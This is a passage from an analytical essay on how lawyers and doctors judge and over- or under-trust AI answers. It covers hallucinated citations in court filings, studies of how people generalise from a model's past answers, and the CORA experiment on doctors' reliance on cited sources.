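In another case, a lawyer researched a brief on Westlaw and then used Microsoft's Copilot to fix the grammar and improve badly phrased sentences. The brief ended up with invented citations, according to the lawyer's declaration in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hallucinated Citations Created When Using Generative AI* (2025). The lawyer seems to have thought that Copilot, like a spelling checker, would leave the content alone. But a language model improves a paragraph by writing a new one, which can include new citations.

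These explanations come from people who were in trouble with a court and had good reason to plead an honest mistake. Judges did not believe the lawyer in *Fletcher*, and they had difficulty believing Aarons. The explanations are also becoming harder to offer. *Beyond the Mirage*, a New York State Bar Association article, refers to hundreds of decisions on the subject and concludes that the profession "has been alerted" to the danger of blind faith in AI. It is fair to infer that lawyers have had the chance to learn of this danger, but only a survey could establish how many have done so.

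### What a count of court cases can show

Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, started his database in April 2025 because he could find little data on hallucinations in legal work. He lists decisions in which the court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material and discussed it more than in passing. He also includes some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that he had identified 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026.

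Most of the American cases involve people who represent themselves. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American entries on 12 October 2026, of which 885 (59%) came from people without lawyers and 587 involved lawyers. In a Canadian study that Law360 Canada published, 87 of 111 decisions (78%) involved self-represented people. Willison quotes Riana Pfefferkorn's analysis of the database for Stanford. Pfefferkorn is not surprised that people who can't afford a lawyer depend on free or cheap AI tools. The figures don't show that lawyers are more careful than laypeople, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted papers each group filed.

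American entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and to 361 in 2026 by the date of Vaquill's count. Warnings about invented cases were spreading at the same time, but more lawyers were also using AI, and Charlotin only began collecting cases in 2025, so the rise doesn't show that the warnings failed.

The number of cases per quarter has recently begun to fall. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes the fall largely to better models and tools. But the counts for the latest quarters may still rise. His list grew by 150 cases between 12 October and 23 November. If he sorts cases by the date of the decision, at least 33 of those belong to earlier quarters, since the fourth has only 117. Lawyers may also be making errors that courts are slower to notice, such as false quotations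 from real cases.

"I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered," Charlotin told Robert. That depends on what they are compared with. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* divides an earlier count of about 955 American cases by the some 40 million court cases filed in the country since January 2023, and gets a rate of one in 41,000. This rate may reassure someone worried about the courts as a whole, but it is of little use to a lawyer deciding how carefully to check a model's work, because many of the 40 million cases presumably involved no AI and the 955 include only errors that somebody caught.

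Write N for the number of AI-assisted filings, e for the share of them that contain invented material, and d for the chance that a court notices such a filing and its decision reaches the database. The number of entries, C, is then roughly

C = N × e × d, so that e = C / (N × d).

We know that the database has 587 entries, but not how many AI-assisted filings American lawyers have made or what share of the bad ones reach the database, so the count is consistent with very different error rates. If lawyers have made a million such filings and half of the bad ones reach the database, about 0.12% of the filings contained invented material. If they have made only 100,000 and one bad filing in ten reaches the database, the share is about 5.9%, or fifty times as high.

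Lawyers find and remove some fabrications before they file, so even a reliable value of e would not be the model's error rate. It also would not show how many lawyers know that models err, because the database doesn't distinguish a lawyer who knew this but was in a hurry from one who mistook a chatbot for a search engine.

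## How people infer what a model can do from what they have seen

A lawyer who knows that language models err still has to decide which answers to doubt. She can't test a model on every question she might ask it, so her predictions depend on how well she generalises from the answers she has seen. She may trust it with a second tax rule because it explained the first correctly, or stop asking it for dates after it got one wrong.

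### From one answer to the next

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the rule behind such guesses the human generalization function. They measured it with an online survey. A participant first read a question and estimated the chance that a language model would answer it correctly. The participant then saw how a model had answered a different question, and could revise the first estimate. Suppose someone gives the model a 70% chance on a question about metabolism, sees it get a chemistry question wrong, and lowers the estimate to 55%. The revision is

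Δ(x | x′, f) = b(x | x′, f) − b(x | f) = 55% − 70% = −15 points.

Here f is the model, x is the question about metabolism and x′ is the one about chemistry. The term b(x | f) is the participant's initial belief that the model will get x right, and b(x | x′, f) is that belief after the participant sees the answer to x′.

The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard tests of language models, on subjects from law and business to logic puzzles. In a pilot with random pairs of questions, most pairs didn't change people's minds. For example, people who see a model answer a question about a television sitcom don't revise their view of its arithmetic. So the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would change people's minds, and used more of those as the survey went on. They collected 18,972 judgments in all.

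When people did revise their beliefs, they did so in fairly regular ways. Given one pair of questions that changed people's beliefs and one that did not, BERT picked out the pair that did about 81% of the time. By its estimates, a wrong answer has a 46% chance of changing someone's belief about another question, compared with 32% for a right answer. Difficulty also seems to matter. People gain little confidence in a model's ability to do complex chemistry when it answers a basic question about colour correctly, but they are likely to lose some when it gets that question wrong.

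These habits limit what a professional learns from experience, because she will apply a lesson only to tasks she sees as related. She may not see a connection between a stranger's birthday and the outcome of a minor court case, though both are the kind of rare fact that models tend to get wrong.

### How a better model can do worse

Developers usually score a model on a fixed list of questions. Vafa and colleagues point out that in practice people choose which questions to give it, and they choose partly by what they have seen it do. They therefore define a model's accuracy in use as

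Σₓ h(x | f) t(x, f(x)).

In this formula, f(x) is the model's answer to question x, and t(x, f(x)) is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The term h(x | f) is question x's share of all the questions people give the model. The sum is the proportion of those questions that the model gets right. A conventional test has the same form, except that the tester fixes the shares in advance, so they don't depend on f.

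This dependence can reverse the ranking of two models. In their example, both models can do all arithmetic. The weaker model can do nothing else. The stronger one can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which students learn first. Suppose there are ten questions of each kind. The weaker model's user realises that it can only do arithmetic and gives it those ten questions, so it scores 100%. The stronger model's user sees it succeed at multivariable calculus, concludes that it can do all mathematics, and gives it all thirty questions. It answers the arithmetic and multivariable calculus questions correctly and scores 67%.

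The stronger model's 20 right answers and 10 errors may be worth more to a user than the weaker model's 10 right answers and no errors. If one error cancels out one right answer, both users net 10 right answers. With the payoffs from Bansal and colleagues' game, 4 cents gained for a right answer and 16 lost for an error, the weaker model's user gains 40 cents and the stronger model's user loses 80.

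Vafa and colleagues then looked for this effect in eight real models, from the small Alpaca to GPT-4, one of the most capable at the time. They used BERT to estimate what people would believe, and scored each model by how well those beliefs matched its right and wrong answers. GPT-4 scored best for a user who relies on any answer that seems more than 50% likely to be right, but worst for a user who insists on 99%, as one might for medical advice. The researchers conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

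The evidence that the largest model was especially misleading is rather thin. At the 99% threshold, GPT-4 scored 0.379 and Alpaca, the best of the eight models, scored 0.392, on a scale from 0 to 1 and with 500 sampled pairs of questions. At 90%, GPT-4 was still ahead. At very high thresholds, the score depends almost entirely on people's confidence in the model's wrong answers, and that confidence works out at just over 60% for all eight models. It is therefore safer to conclude that people would have trusted too many wrong answers from any of them.

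After seeing Llama-2, an open model from 2023, answer an economics question correctly, people became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but it got the arithmetic wrong. The model also solved one football puzzle about players swapping positions and failed another with almost the same wording. It correctly answered a question about what Hume thought morality was based on, but gave the wrong answer when asked which of two scenarios involved a clear moral wrong. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) cites research that calls this pattern "potemkin understanding". For example, a model may define metaphor correctly but fail to recognise one, which would be easy for a person who understood the definition.

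### Judging a machine as if it were a person

Why would anyone expect a model that can do economics to be able to add? Presumably because an economist can. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, give the name human projection to the assumption that what is hard or easy for people is hard or easy for an AI. They write the difficulty that a user perceives as

λ × (difficulty for people) + (1 − λ) × (difficulty for the AI),

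where λ lies between 0 and 1. A user with a λ of 0 sees the AI's difficulties as they are, and one with a λ of 1 sees only what people find difficult.

The researchers needed to test for projection with tasks whose difficulty for people differed from their difficulty for the model. They took 414 multiple-choice problems from an international mathematics test for schools and measured the difficulty of each by the share of adults who got it wrong. ChatGPT 3.5 got 82% of the problems right, and its success was unrelated to human difficulty. It failed about one in five of the problems that almost everyone could solve, and about the same share of those that most people got wrong.

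The researchers then asked 911 people to predict ChatGPT's success on some of these problems. Accurate predictions would have stayed at about 82% at every difficulty level. Instead, they fell from around 90% on the easiest problems to around 65% on the hardest, so people overestimated ChatGPT on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones. Another 222 people predicted how a random person would do, and their predictions fell about twice as steeply. So people did not treat ChatGPT entirely like a person, though Dreyfuss and Raux think part of the difference is because people expect machines to be better at mathematics in general.

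Participants also revised their predictions as if they were judging a person. They raised their expectations of ChatGPT more after seeing it solve a hard problem than an easy one, and lowered them more after seeing it fail an easy problem than a hard one. These inferences would be sensible for a school pupil, since one who can't do simple sums will probably struggle with algebra. They were mistaken for ChatGPT 3.5, because a failure on simple sums was no more useful than any other failure for predicting how it would do at algebra.

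Dreyfuss and Raux avoid calling projection irrational. Someone who knows little about how an AI works needs some basis for predicting what it can do, and human difficulty is at least familiar. A user could instead judge each task only by the AI's record on that task, which would eventually be more accurate but would take many more trials. The harm from projection depends on how much the AI's pattern of errors differs from the human one.

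### From beliefs to decisions

A mistaken belief might not matter if people corrected it with practice. Dreyfuss and Raux gave participants 60 rounds of practice. In each round, a participant gave a mathematics problem to either a random person or an AI, then saw whether the chosen solver got it right. Half of the problems were easy for people, who solved 78% of them, and half were hard for people, who solved 23%. The AI solved 66% of each kind. At the end, participants decided who should solve ten problems of each kind.

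The best choice was to give people the easy problems and the AI the hard ones, which would yield 7.8 + 6.6 = 14.4 correct answers on average. Giving the AI everything would yield 13.2, and giving people everything would yield 10.1. A participant who projects will tend to miss this, because after seeing the AI beat people on hard problems, she assumes it is better at math in general and expects it to beat them on easy ones too.

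One group used an AI called "Morgan", which had a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. The other group used a "black box" that the instructions described in neutral language. In Morgan's group, 34% of participants gave the AI everything, compared with 15% in the other group. Fewer participants made the best choice with Morgan (55%) than with the black box (73%). Since commercial chatbots often have names and speak in the first person, their design may make it harder to see where they fail.

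But the groups had only 59 and 58 people, so the 34% and 15% are about 20 people and 9. In an earlier sample of 309 people, the neutral presentation also reduced over-adoption, but it did not lead more people to make the best choice. Dreyfuss and Raux suspect that many people in that sample misjudged which problems people found hard, and in the later sample the researchers labelled the problems "grade school" and "high school". The neutral presentation also made people expect less of the AI from the start, but the effect on over-adoption remained after the researchers adjusted for this.

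Projection can also put people off a good tool. ParentData, a website for parents, offers a chatbot called Dewey, which matches each question to an answer its staff have already checked. When Dewey fails, it usually gives a sound answer to some other question. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current and expectant parents five real exchanges with Dewey, three with useful answers and two with useless ones. For one group, the useless answers came from misunderstandings that a reasonable person might have made, and for the other, from odd ones. For example, if a parent asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat is useless but understandable, while a comparison of baby food brands is just as useless and also bizarre.

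Trust fell in both groups, but it fell 75% further among those who saw the odd errors. Afterwards, 39% of them asked for a link to the chatbot rather than to a collection of articles, compared with 49% of the other group. Within three weeks, 1.3% of them had gone on to use Dewey, compared with 3.3% of the other group. Those percentages represent about 6 and 15 people, so the difference is weak evidence by itself, but it is consistent with the other results. Parents had rated most of Dewey's answers as very useful, and an odd mistake was no better evidence of poor quality than an understandable one. The larger loss of trust was therefore undertrust, which a lawyer might also show by dropping a generally accurate research tool because of one absurd answer.

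A more recent experiment gives some reason to doubt that people always react this way. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 American adults watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. It got one, three or five wrong, and the errors fell either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. A random draw set the price, and participants paid it only if it was no higher than their bid, so it was in their interest to bid what they thought the chance was worth.

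People bid less after seeing more errors, with averages of 27, 24 and 21 cents. The type of diagram the errors were on made little difference. Bids averaged 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 cents after errors on complex ones, a gap that could be due to chance. The researchers had expected errors on simple diagrams to lower bids clearly more.

Participants still showed some traces of projection. Errors on simple diagrams lowered their general expectations of how useful AI would be to them more than errors on complex diagrams did. Among participants who rarely read or watched anything about AI, those who saw five errors on simple diagrams bid less than those who saw five on complex ones.

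Anthis and colleagues suggest that people's reactions to a tool's uneven abilities depend on whether those abilities match their expectations and how clearly they can see what the tool can and can't do. A calculator is very unlike a person, since it can multiply huge numbers but can't hold a conversation, yet nobody is confused about what it is for. In the experiment, all the errors fell at one end of a simple scale, so participants could learn the pattern quickly. This fits Bansal and colleagues' finding that people work better with an AI whose errors follow a single rule. If the errors language models make at work were as orderly, projection might be a temporary problem.

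### Whether current models still fail at easy things

ChatGPT 3.5, Llama-2 and the original GPT-4 are now obsolete. If the same tasks were hard for their successors as for people, people could predict the newer models' errors well by judging what a person would find hard, and much of the worry would disappear.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 recent models in November 2026 on 544 questions that people find easy. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four that require the same skill but differ in details such as names, word order or layout. The five best models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, the same five models succeeded on 86%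 of the groups on average.

Part of this drop is arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, with random errors, would get 16 answers in a row right only 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 61% of the time. The models did much better than that because their errors cluster on certain questions. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, got 97.8% of single tries right and had a 97.5% chance of getting a question right four times out of four. When it failed a question, it nearly always failed it again, so a user who asked twice to be safe would usually have received the same wrong answer. Other models were less consistent, and across all 18, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got right on some tries and wrong on others.

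Misreading an image accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and the most common mistakes were about positions or directions and about the number of objects. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate collection of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also shows consistent weaknesses. On mathematical and symbolic tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra met the strict standard for 98% of the groups. People who see models write poems assume that they won't make mistakes in simple arithmetic. This assumption is now mostly right for the best models, though as recently as December 2025, *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) took as its starting point that it was wrong.

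This depends on the settings, however. Many models can work through a problem at length before they answer, and users or developers can often choose how much of this they do. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon met the strict standard for 97.5% of the mathematical and symbolic groups at high effort, but only 55% at low effort. The setting made little difference on visual groups (70% at high effort and 67% at low). Someone whose employer has chosen a fast, cheap setting may therefore still see the old kind of error from a model with a reputation for no longer making it.

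Kelly and colleagues also compared which tasks were hard for people and for models, and found the order reversed. People did worst on mathematical and symbolic tasks, at 76%, and best on visual ones, at 84%. The models scored 98% on the mathematical and symbolic tasks and 83% on the visual ones. Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders. A person who assumed that these models struggle with the same tasks as people would have expected the most errors on mathematical and symbolic tasks, where the models made few.

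The reversal may be partly due to the researchers keeping only questions that at least one of several models had answered incorrectly. A sum that a recent model gets wrong is probably fiddly, and people without a calculator will make mistakes on fiddly sums too. This selection also means the error rates can't be taken as estimates for everyday work, where most questions haven't been chosen because a model got them wrong.

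Human difficulty is a better guide to models' failures on tests that were not designed around those failures. *KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) used 339 mathematics problems from South Korea's college entrance exam, with human error rates based on hundreds of thousands of candidates. When the models could reason at length, human difficulty explained about 18% of the variation in their average accuracy from problem to problem, compared with 0.2% for ChatGPT 3.5 on school mathematics. Predicting models' performance from what people find hard has therefore become somewhat more accurate in mathematics, but there are fewer errors to predict. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, got 99.4% of the problems right, which leaves about two errors.

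The match between what people find hard and what models find hard also varies from model to model. Park and colleagues found that, of two models with almost the same score, one can fail on the problems that candidates found hard and the other on those they found easy. *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, reports that models generally do better on items that people get right. But GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, solved 72.5% of the 43 items on which all three human judgments were wrong.

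A long spell of reasoning may be a poor sign that a model is struggling with a question. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, wrote more on problems that people find hard, even when it could solve them easily. As the model was given more room to reason, the problems it found difficult also matched those people find difficult less closely. A user who double-checked only the answers that took longest would often be checking the wrong ones.

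### What remains of the older argument

The stronger model in the calculus example fails at a subject easier than one it has mastered. In written mathematics, the best models now have few gaps of this kind, so someone who sees one solve a hard problem can usually trust it with an easier one. The claim that an AI's success is unrelated to how hard people find a problem was true of ChatGPT 3.5 on 414 problems, but it is not true of language models in general.

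Less has changed when a user moves from one kind of task to another. Suppose a lawyer sees a model analyse a difficult indemnity clause without a mistake, then gives it a photograph of a road accident and asks which car was further to the left. A human colleague would find the photograph easier, but the model may well be more likely to get it wrong, since judging positions in images is the largest single source of error in *Humanity's First Exam*. Doctors and accountants face a similar risk with charts, handwritten notes and scanned forms.

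A model can fail a question that is nearly identical to ones it answers correctly. When one of the 12 best models failed in a group of four similar questions, it usually failed on only one and got the other three right on every try. Kelly and colleagues describe one spatial group in which 15 of the 18 models failed on the same question, while the other three questions caused almost no errors. A careful user who tried those three first would have had good reason to trust the model with the fourth. In some cases, a model gave the textbook answer to a famous riddle even though the researchers had changed a key detail. A standard contract with one altered clause might lead to the same mistake, though the study did not test contracts.

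This complicates the advice in the ABA's Opinion 512 that a lawyer can test a tool on a sample of her documents. A random sample will still give her an estimate of how often the tool fails, but it may not show her which documents to worry about if the failures depend on details she would never think relevant. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, argues that the benefit people get from an AI depends on whether they can find the areas where it is reliable, and that a model can be very good on average and still be hard to use well. He cites management consultants whom AI helped with some realistic tasks and hindered with others that looked similar.

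Better models also give their users fewer errors to learn from. If a model errs on 3% of the questions someone asks, and the errors are independent, the chance that her first 20 answers contain no errors is 0.97²⁰, or about 54%. She may not recognise the errors that do occur. In the survey by Vafa and colleagues, wrong answers were the most likely to change people's beliefs, and she will see few of them. Her high opinion of the model is justified on average, but she has little evidence about where it fails.

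The researchers ran their survey when people had less experience with AI, and expected the human generalization function to change. The weak reaction to errors on simple diagrams in 2026 may be an early sign that it has, at least among people who follow the subject. Finding out how today's professionals generalise would require a new survey with current models, preferably of lawyers and doctors.

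*Humanity's First Exam* uses questions that need no special knowledge, so high scores on it tell us little about how reliably a model recalls obscure facts, such as the name of a minor precedent. A person can copy the name of a real case far more easily than write a persuasive argument around it, so a lawyer who has written a persuasive argument is unlikely to have invented the case. For a language model, the name may well be the harder part, as rare facts generally are. A lawyer who relies on a model's citations because its argument is good is judging the model as she would a colleague.

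## Whether professionals notice a wrong answer

A lawyer who can't predict where a model will fail may still catch an error when she reads it, but only if something makes her doubt the answer. The answer may conflict with what she already knows, or something in it may make her suspicious, such as a hesitant tone or a source that doesn't fit. Researchers have tested both kinds of warning, most informatively in an experiment with doctors.

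### An assistant that shows its sources

Chanda, Wies and colleagues built CORA, an assistant for questions about skin disease (*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, 2026). CORA searches clinical guidelines and a dermatology textbook before it answers, then displays the passages it used. Many people in medicine regard displayed sources as the main safeguard against a model's errors, because they expect a doctor who sees a source to check the answer against it.

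Forty-six doctors from 21 countries took part, and all but three had finished their specialist training. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. For each question, the doctor first chose an answer alone. The screen then showed CORA's answer with the cited passages, and the doctor rated whether each passage contained enough information to support that answer. The instructions were to rate this whether or not the doctor believed the answer. Finally, the doctor kept the original choice or changed it. Nobody told the doctors which answers were right, and their invitations hadn't mentioned that CORA would get some questions wrong.

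The 46 doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they reconsidered their answers with CORA. Of these doctors, 37 improved, eight stayed level and one got worse. Part of the gain may come simply from thinking about each question twice. The study can't rule this out, because no group reconsidered its answers without CORA.

These totals don't show whether the doctors noticed CORA's errors. To find out, we need to separate the decisions by who was initially right. The researchers give the counts for cases where only the doctor or only CORA was right, and the other rows follow by subtraction.

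| Doctor's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 | 6 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 | 17 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 | 61 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 | 44 |

Chanda and colleagues took two measures from earlier research on AI advice. Relative AI reliance covers the cases where the person was wrong and the AI right, and is the share in which the person adopted the AI's answer:

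110 / 171 = 64.3%.

Relative self-reliance covers the cases where the person was right and the AI wrong, and is the share in which the person kept their own answer:

31 / 48 = 64.6%.

The doctors adopted CORA's answer in 64% of the cases where it would correct them, and gave up a right answer in 35% of the cases where it would mislead them (17 cases). An ideal user would accept every correction and never give up a right answer. Someone who ignores the AI would never change their answer, and someone who always accepts its answer would be misled every time. The doctors were misled less often than that, so they must have noticed some of CORA's errors.

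This can happen to a competent doctor. In the 219 cases where only the doctor or only CORA was right, CORA was right in 171 (78%). A doctor who disagreed with CORA was therefore usually wrong, and she had to identify the roughly one in five disagreements where she should keep her own answer.

A more accurate model would make this harder. The doctors used a version of CORA that ran on Llama-4 Scout, an open-weight model from 2025, which the researchers chose partly because a clinic could run it on its own computers without sending patient data elsewhere. With GPT-5, CORA got 93% of the questions in a larger test right. Suppose doctors who are right 71% of the time use that version, and that their errors are independent of CORA's. Among the cases where only one of them is right, the doctor's share is then

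(0.71 × 0.07) / (0.71 × 0.07 + 0.29 × 0.93) ≈ 16%,

or about one in six. There would be fewer errors to catch, but each would be harder to tell from the many cases in which the doctor was wrong.

The doctors' errors weren't independent of CORA's. Their first answers were wrong 27% of the time when CORA was right and 48% of the time when it was wrong. In the 44 cases where CORA and the doctor's first answer were both wrong, the doctor never ended up with the right answer. The doctors started with the right answer on only about half of CORA's errors, whereas people who rely on a professional to catch a model's mistakes tend to assume that the professional will know the right answer when the model is wrong.

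### When a citation seems to fit

The doctors rated whether the cited passages supported each wrong answer. They kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%) when they judged that none did, but in only 8 of 23 (35%) when they judged that at least one did.

These numbers are small, so the true rates could be quite different. The 95% confidence intervals run from 79% to 100% and from 17% to 53%. They don't overlap, so the difference is probably real, but the citations may not have caused it. The researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random. The doctors rated them after seeing CORA's answer, and a doctor who already found the answer convincing may have read the passage more generously, despite the instructions. Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that would settle this, in which right and wrong answers come with sources that support them, contradict them or only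 share their topic.

The most misleading sources are probably those that are relevant but don't settle the question. A passage can be about the right disease and the right drug but lack the fact that decides the answer. Someone who checks only that the source exists and is relevant will accept the wrong answer. Lawyers have the same difficulty when a brief cites a real case that doesn't support its claim.

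The 92% is weaker evidence of vigilance than it looks, because doctors who saw no supporting citation also turned down most of CORA's right answers. When CORA was right and the doctor wrong, she adopted its answer in only 17 of 50 such cases. With a supporting citation, the doctors adopted 93 of 121 right answers (77%) and gave way to 15 of 23 wrong ones (65%). The citations made them much more willing to accept an answer, but don't seem to have made them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

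Still, the citations were useful. On the 192 questions that three doctors rated, CORA was right 93% of the time when most of the doctors found support for its answer in at least one source, and 66% of the time when they didn't. A doctor can sensibly use the sources to decide which answers to examine first, but it would be a mistake to stop examining an answer because a source supports it.

Other forms of justification have had similar effects. *AI CONSILIUM* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which systematically biased AI advice lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. In another experiment, explanations written by a language model made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, though many of the explanations contained errors. Knowing about AI does not seem to be enough either. In a trial that Chanda and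 colleagues cite, flawed suggestions also lowered the accuracy of physicians trained in AI literacy.

### The cost of refusing good advice

Suppose the doctors had simply copied CORA's answer every time. They would have been right whenever CORA was, which is the first and third rows of the table:

473 + 171 = 644 of 736, or 87.5%.

This is almost five percentage points better than the 82.6% the doctors achieved using their own judgement. By going against CORA, they kept 31 right answers where CORA was wrong. But they lost 67 others, because they declined 61 corrections and dropped a right answer that CORA shared in six cases. (These six may have been slips, or second thoughts after reading the sources.) The net loss was 36 answers. The doctors therefore lost far more right answers through undertrust than through overtrust, since they gave up a right answer for CORA's wrong one only 17 times.

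The doctors could not have known that always following CORA would work well on these questions. They had no figures for CORA's accuracy or their own, and after 16 questions without feedback they had little basis for guessing.

An older trial found an even larger gap. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American doctors up to six difficult cases each in late 2023. Half could use GPT-4 along with their usual resources, and the rest had only the usual resources. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 by itself scored 92%, so the doctors who could use it evidently missed most of the benefit.

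Undertrust probably explains some of this, but not necessarily all of it. The researchers had refined their instructions to GPT-4 over several attempts, while the doctors had to work out for themselves what to ask. A doctor who asks a vague question and gets a mediocre answer is right to be unimpressed. The 92% also comes from only three runs through the same six cases. However, Bokov and colleagues report that in a 2026 trial, doctors using AI again did not clearly beat the AI alone, although AI improved their diagnoses whether they consulted it before or after forming their own opinion.

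Professionals still have reason to watch for errors, even though deferring to the model would have worked on the average score in the CORA experiment. That score counts every wrong answer equally, whether a doctor missed a correction that CORA offered or abandoned a diagnosis that she had right. A patient, a licensing board or a court might see a great difference, because in the second case the doctor made things worse by using the tool.

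One can work out how much this matters. If the doctors had always followed CORA, they would have abandoned 48 right answers and missed no corrections. In fact they abandoned 23 and missed 61. Let an abandoned right answer be w times as bad as a missed correction. The two ways of working do equal harm when

48w = 23w + 61,

which gives w ≈ 2.4. Anyone who thinks that spoiling a right answer is three times as bad as failing to improve a wrong one should prefer what the doctors actually did. Someone who thinks the two are equally bad should prefer to follow CORA.

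Professional duties mostly support the first view, because they concern one client or patient at a time. The 110 corrections would be no defence in a lawsuit about one of the 23 reversals. The Federation of State Medical Boards also expects a doctor to be able to explain why she followed an AI's recommendation, and "it is usually right" may not satisfy a board if she had good grounds for a different diagnosis. But a patient who gets the wrong treatment because his doctor rejected a correct suggestion is harmed just as badly. The 61 missed corrections are easy to overlook because the original answers were already wrong.

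The experiment also can't show how serious the errors were, because a multiple-choice test gives the same mark for confusing two kinds of rosacea as for missing a melanoma. Deciding how far doctors should defer would require knowing whether they catch the dangerous errors.

### What readers can tell from the text

Unlike doctors answering questions about skin disease, many users know too little about the question at hand to draw on their own knowledge, so they have to judge an answer by how it reads. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well this works for 301 American adults without special expertise. Each participant read a model's answers to 40 questions, with a short explanation of each, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

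The researchers also compared people's confidence in the models' answers with the probability each model assigned to its answer, which users normally don't see. They tested how well each separated right answers from wrong ones by measuring how often a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect score is 1, and guessing would score 0.5. The probabilities from the three models, GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a version of GPT-4o, scored between 0.75 and 0.78. The confidence of people who read the models' explanations scored between 0.59 and 0.60.

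The models had usable information about which of their answers were doubtful, but very little of it reached the reader. An explanation for a wrong answer looked much like an explanation for a right one. Participants also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. They may have done so partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. This lowered accuracy to 55% for GPT-3.5 and 50% for PaLM2, so a participant who expected ordinary performance would have guessed too high. But the choice of questions can't explain why people were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

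In a second experiment, the researchers varied how long the explanations were and how sure they sounded. For GPT-3.5, a long explanation typically had 115 words and a short one 34. People were more confident in answers with long explanations, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.54 on this with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure", a difference too small to be meaningful.

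Tone, by contrast, could be useful. People trusted an answer less when the model wrote that it wasn't sure. This is little help in ordinary use, because a model's wording may be unrelated to its internal confidence. So the researchers looked only at ratings where the two happened to match, with hesitant wording for low-confidence answers and firm wording for high-confidence ones. In those ratings, people's estimates were more accurate, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong. A product that made the wording match the model's confidence could therefore help its users notice errors.

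Even so, the participants' final answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overrode it, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model would have been right in 39%. The models were right on about 50% of all the questions, so the participants had some sense of which answers were weak, but they had no better answers to replace them with. A professional who can look the matter up would get more from the same warning.

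All three models are obsolete, and newer ones make fewer mistakes. But chatbot users still usually see prose without probabilities, and the remaining errors may be harder to spot. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* describes the current problem as plausible citations and mostly correct summaries whose errors people miss. *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) shows that even people assigned to look for faults can miss them. In an exercise at a Portuguese university, evaluators rated several models' answers over three rounds on separate criteria such as correctness, relevance and consistency. They often failed to keep the criteria separate, and as the tasks became denser they relied more on surface features and so accepted well-formed wrong answers.

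### Whether people learn which adviser to distrust

A single wrong answer may reveal little, but a user who keeps getting bad advice might grow suspicious of its source. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested an extreme case of this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant and could change their answers. The researchers had instructed some assistants to always argue for the right answer and others to always argue for the wrong one.

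When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they adjusted quickly, following the consistently right assistant 67% of the time and the consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the right assistant persuaded them 38% of the time and the wrong one 48%. The researchers treat the two as equally persuasive, so in effect participants without feedback could not tell which assistant was right.

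The questions were meant to be hard to judge. Students who answered them alone in a preliminary test were right 47% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. The participants in the first of the four experiments were also undergraduates, and no lawyer would choose a research tool that argues for falsehoods on purpose. So the experiment shows how people fare with almost no knowledge of their own. An exception in the results supports this reading, because assistants arguing for the truth did have an advantage over those arguing for a falsehood when the participant was already very confident in an answer. People can use what they know to resist a bad argument, but a good argument alone does little to protect people without that knowledge.

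Professionals often work without this kind of feedback. A lawyer may find out within weeks that a case doesn't exist, because her opponent will look it up, but she may never find out that a summary left out a helpful clause. The doctors in the CORA experiment got no feedback at all, which may be one reason they neither learned to rely on it more nor identified the kind of question it failed on.

### Arguing with the model

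Many people routinely question the model when they suspect an error, and doing so feels like checking. The best-known evidence on what happens when they do comes from an experiment with management consultants, which used technology that is now outdated.

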